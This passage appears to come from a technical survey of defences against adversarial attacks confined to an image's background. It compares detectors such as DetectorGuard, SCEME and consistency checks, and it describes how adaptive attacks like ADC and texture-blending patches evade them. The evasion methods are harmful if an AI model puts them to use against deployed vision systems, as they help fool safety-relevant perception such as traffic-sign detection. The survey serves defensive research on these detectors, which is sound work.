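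Li, Liu and colleagues tested attackers who knew about TaintRadar. Attacks that also tried to mislead its search for the responsible region succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attackers did better by choosing a wrong label that already ranked high, so that its rank wouldn't drop far. TaintRadar still caught 68% of these attacks when they targeted photographs of a single class. These are the developers' own tests, and no comparable test exists for subtle background attacks.

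### A guarantee against one small patch

Xiang and Mittal (2021) proved that their system, *DetectorGuard*, catches certain patch attacks whatever the attacker does. These attacks are meant to hide an object from a network that draws boxes around objects. DetectorGuard runs a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If the second network finds evidence of an object where the first has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm.

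The proof depends on keeping the second network's features local. Each feature depends on a window r pixels wide, and the windows are s pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along each side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, this is 8 features, so a patch can corrupt at most 64 of the 2,304 features in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. Xiang and Mittal assume that the attacker sets all the corrupted features to the worst possible values. If the remaining features still show enough evidence of the object, no patch of that size can hide it without triggering an alarm.

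The table shows the share of objects with this guarantee when the first network is YOLOv4. The patch covers about 0.6% of a square image, and the guarantee must hold for every position in the stated area.

| Dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it | Clean images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
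| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

The guarantee covers more objects when the patch is in the background far from the object, because a patch there can't affect the features on the object. Even then, most objects have no guarantee, and the proof doesn't cover several patches or a change to the entire background.

The same idea could help against larger background changes if the defender knows where the object is. If the object is 200 pixels square, about 20 windows along each side fit entirely inside it, and no background change can affect the resulting 400 or so features. An operator could compare an answer based on these features with the main encoder's answer. This is an inference from how the network works, and it wouldn't apply to CLIP's vision transformers, whose patches exchange information across the whole image. Using only local features can also reduce accuracy. According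 to Xiang and Mittal, the best provably robust classifier of the time lost more than 20% accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

### Patches that blend in

Another approach is to train a network to recognize patches. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, trained one for each of several patch attacks, using 500 attacked images and their 500 clean originals. They then designed an attack that makes its patches small and similar in texture to the image beneath them. It minimizes

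attack loss + λ₁ · (patch area) + λ₂ · (size of the change in texture)

and searches for the best positions and shapes as well as the best colors. The table shows results for attacks that make Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects, miss a person in a COCO photograph. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Attack | Patch area relative to the person | Patch detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPatch, fixed in the upper left corner | 96.7% | 97.2% |
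| AdvPatch, fixed in the center of the person | 18.6% | 87.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' attack | 9.4% | 73.1% |

DPatch is the closest of these to a background attack. It needed a patch almost as large as the person, which also made it easy to recognize. Zhu and colleagues attribute the size to the patch's position, since a patch in a distant corner has to grow until it can influence the features used to detect the person. Attacks on encoders might also need a larger area when confined to the background, which would make them easier to recognize. The effect may be smaller for CLIP, because its attention lets distant parts of the image influence one another.

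When Zhu and colleagues kept the positions found by their attack but dropped the limit on texture, the patch detector's accuracy rose to 85.3%, so texture affected detection separately from position. An attacker who can use the whole background could choose areas where the necessary change looks natural. The attack on Faster R-CNN didn't use the patch detector's gradient, so an attacker who optimized against the patch detector directly might lower its accuracy further.

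### Agreement within a scene

Other detectors check whether several descriptions of the same scene agree. In segmentation, a detector could label two overlapping crops separately and compare the labels of the pixels they share. The labels might disagree if an altered background appears in only one crop. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2018 method by Xiao and colleagues that uses differences in spatial context between clean and attacked images, but doesn't test it on attacks confined to the background.

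Klingner and colleagues' detector uses a network that predicts the category and distance of every pixel. At the outline of a car, the color, category and distance should change together. The detector extracts edges from the image and from each prediction, compares the three sets of edges in pairs, and flags the image if at least two pairs match poorly.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 37% of PGD attacks with a strength of 2 brightness levels on Cityscapes street scenes, 85% at 4 levels and 100% at 8. On KITTI, another set of driving images, it caught 31% at 4 levels and 71% at 8. These strengths are averages over the whole image. The detector also flagged 99% of Cityscapes images with random noise at 4 levels, so an alarm doesn't always mean an attack.

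Klingner and colleagues expected trouble detecting local changes because the detector compares edges across the whole image. On clean KITTI images, the average similarity between the category edges and the distance edges was 0.44. If an attack lowered it to 0.20 in a quarter of the image, the overall average would fall only to 0.38. They suggest running the detector on smaller patches, which would require the stricter thresholds described above.

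Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, claim that their method works wherever the perturbation lies. They run one network that draws boxes around objects and another that outlines each object. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. With m matches among n₁ detections from the first network and n₂ from the second, their consistency score simplifies to

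C = 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

They tested it on 1,000 road photographs, using PGD on the whole image with a budget of 16/255. AUROC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of networks and reached 99.9% for the best. They also report detecting a physical patch designed to make a network miss traffic signs. None of the main tests confined the perturbation to part of the image, so they don't establish that location is irrelevant.

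The formula also suggests that local attacks can escape detection in scenes with many objects. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects, and a background perturbation makes one network mislabel one of them. C would fall from 1 to 0.9, close to the 0.91 average for clean images with one of the tested pairs. In a photograph with a single object, the same mistake would lower C from 1 to 0. If an attack makes both networks miss every object, there is nothing to compare. *Attack Anything* alters the objects' surroundings to try to make one network miss them all.

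Chen and colleagues also attacked both networks at once and rewarded the attack for making the networks' outputs agree. AUROC stayed at 95% with the weight they highlight for this reward. This is encouraging, but the developers again ran the test themselves, and the attack again changed the whole image.

### How attackers make the context fit

Other detectors check whether an object fits its surroundings. If an attacker makes a model label a stop sign at an intersection as a speed limit sign, for example, the new label may not fit the intersection. SCEME builds a profile of each object's relationships with the other objects, the background and the scene. It trains a separate autoencoder for each category on clean profiles, then flags an object if the autoencoder for its predicted category reconstructs its profile poorly.

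Yin and colleagues defeated SCEME with an attack called ADC. It first changes the image until the network gives the wrong label, then adjusts the resulting context profiles until the autoencoders accept them. Finally, it changes the image again so the network produces both the wrong label and the adjusted profiles. The budget was 10 brightness levels. The table shows the share of successful attacks that escaped SCEME on PASCAL VOC when SCEME's false-positive rate was 10%.

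| Aim of the attack | Attack that ignores SCEME | ADC |
|---|---|---|
| Give an object the wrong label | 19.9% | 90.5% |
| Hide an object | 30.1% | 87.2% |
| Make an object appear | 43.6% | 96.4% |

About 80% of all ADC attacks meant to cause a wrong label fooled the network and escaped detection, compared with 19% of ordinary attacks. An attacker who trained a copy of the whole system on different images escaped detection about as often.

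In one example, ADC made the network label a car as a TV monitor and part of the parking lot as a table, which gave the false TV monitor label a plausible setting. An attack confined to the background can change the evidence that a context check relies on, so it may be well suited to evading such a check. However, the object's features still come partly from its unaltered pixels, which could limit how well the false context fits.

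Yin and colleagues tested a version of ADC that could change only the target object. It produced the wrong label for 66.7% of objects, down from 88.6% for the unrestricted version, and 88.7% of the successful attacks escaped detection, about the same share as without the restriction. For attacks that make an object appear, the restriction lowered the success rate from 68.2% to 34.5%, and 95.2% of the successful attacks escaped detection. This second test would be close to a background attack if the target was a region of empty background. But the paper defines the target region by the box around a real object, so it is unclear which pixels the attacker could change.

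### Removing the background and comparing the answers

If the attacker has changed only the background, the object's pixels are still clean. A detector can therefore paint everything outside the object gray, run the model again, and flag the image if the label changes.

With a correct mask that the attacker can't influence, this test has an unusually strong property. The attacked image x′ and the clean image x have the same object, so g(x′) and g(x) are identical. Suppose the model gives the clean image the same label with and without its background. If the attack changes the label, then

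f(x′) ≠ f(x) = f(g(x)) = f(g(x′))

and the detector must flag the image. This is true even if the attacker knows everything about the detector, because no change to the background can affect the gray version. The argument follows from the definitions and needs no assumption about the size of the perturbation.

The result is weaker for a bare encoder because the detector needs a threshold. Suppose the detector accepts an image if its embedding lies within a distance θ of the gray version's embedding. If it accepts both the clean and the attacked image, their embeddings are at most 2θ apart, by the triangle inequality. But removing an ordinary background can move the embedding considerably, so a threshold large enough to accept most clean images may also let an attacker move the embedding far enough to do harm.

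*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives limited support for removing backgrounds. The experiment placed images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, on backgrounds of random noise and attacked the combined images with FGSM. Removing the background made classifiers much more robust. The paper describes the improvement as an upper limit because it assumes that the system can reliably find the object. The experiment measured classification accuracy, so it gives no detection or false-positive rates.

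False alarms are likely to be the main problem on ordinary photographs. Removing the water around the water ouzel in Agarwal and colleagues' example could change CLIP's label even if nobody has attacked the image. If a gray background lowered CLIP's accuracy as much as their changes of scenery did, the false-positive rate would be at least about 24%. At that rate, the test would raise about 24,000 false alarms on 100,000 images containing 100 attacks. Even if it caught every attack, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

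An operator could reduce false alarms by trying several substitute backgrounds and accepting the image if any of them produces the same label as the submitted image. The attacker still can't change these versions, but has more labels to choose from. If the substitutes produce "dog", "wolf" and "fox", an attack that changes the label from "dog" to "wolf" passes. Training the encoder on images with gray backgrounds might work better, since it would make the encoder depend less on scenery.

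The test also depends on finding the object correctly. Tong and colleagues point out that defenses that segment an image at prediction time are vulnerable to attacks on the segmentation. A shifted mask could leave altered pixels in the gray version, where they might produce the same wrong label. Even without such an attack, a coarse mask can include altered pixels around the object's outline. Shrinking the mask by a few pixels would help exclude them but would also remove some of the object.

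Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the segmentation network should have a different design from the encoder it helps protect. When they attacked a network for locating objects, the accuracy score of a segmentation network with the same underlying design fell from 19.8 to 1.5, while that of a Swin Transformer, which has a different design, fell from 21.0 to 9.4. With different designs, an attack on the encoder should be less likely to fool the segmentation network by accident, but an attacker who knows the segmentation network can still optimize the attack against both.

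The simplest way around the test is to alter the object as well. Someone who can edit the whole file has no technical reason to leave the object alone, and an attack on both regions can change the encoder's output whether or not the background is removed. The test is most useful when the attacker controls only the surroundings, such as the wallpaper on a computer screen or a poster behind a product.

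The table lists the main detector families and the evidence for how each would respond to a background attack.

| Detector family | Signal | Expected effect of confinement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | Average or median grain | Weaker at the same budget; a median can miss changes to under half the image | Inference; *Detecting Adversarial Examples* tested PGD on MNIST |
| Separate patch scores | The most unusual patch | No dilution, but a stricter threshold | Inference; Klingner and colleagues suggest the approach without testing it |
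| Embedding of the attacked encoder | Distance from clean embeddings | Little change if the embedding moves as far | Inference from attacks on whole images |
| Embedding of another encoder | Similarity to captions or clean images | Probably weaker | Inference from how attacks transfer |
| Altering the image and comparing answers | Change in the answer | No dilution, but larger perturbations may survive mild changes | Indirect; noise and compression weakened MedFocusLeak |
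| Search for a responsible region | Drop in the label's rank when covered | Good for small, visible patches; doubtful for faint, widespread changes | Li, Liu and colleagues tested patches in image corners |
| Certified patch detection | Evidence of an object that has no box | No guarantee beyond one small patch | Proof and measurements by Xiang and Mittal |
| Agreement between tasks | Mismatched edges or objects | Weaker for local changes in busy scenes | Inference; Chen and colleagues mainly tested whole-image attacks |
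| Context checks | Poor fit between an object and its setting | The attacker may be able to make the setting fit | Yin and colleagues evaded a check by changing whole images |
| Background removal | Different answers with and without the background | Strong if the mask is correct, but with many false alarms | Logical argument; no detection test found |
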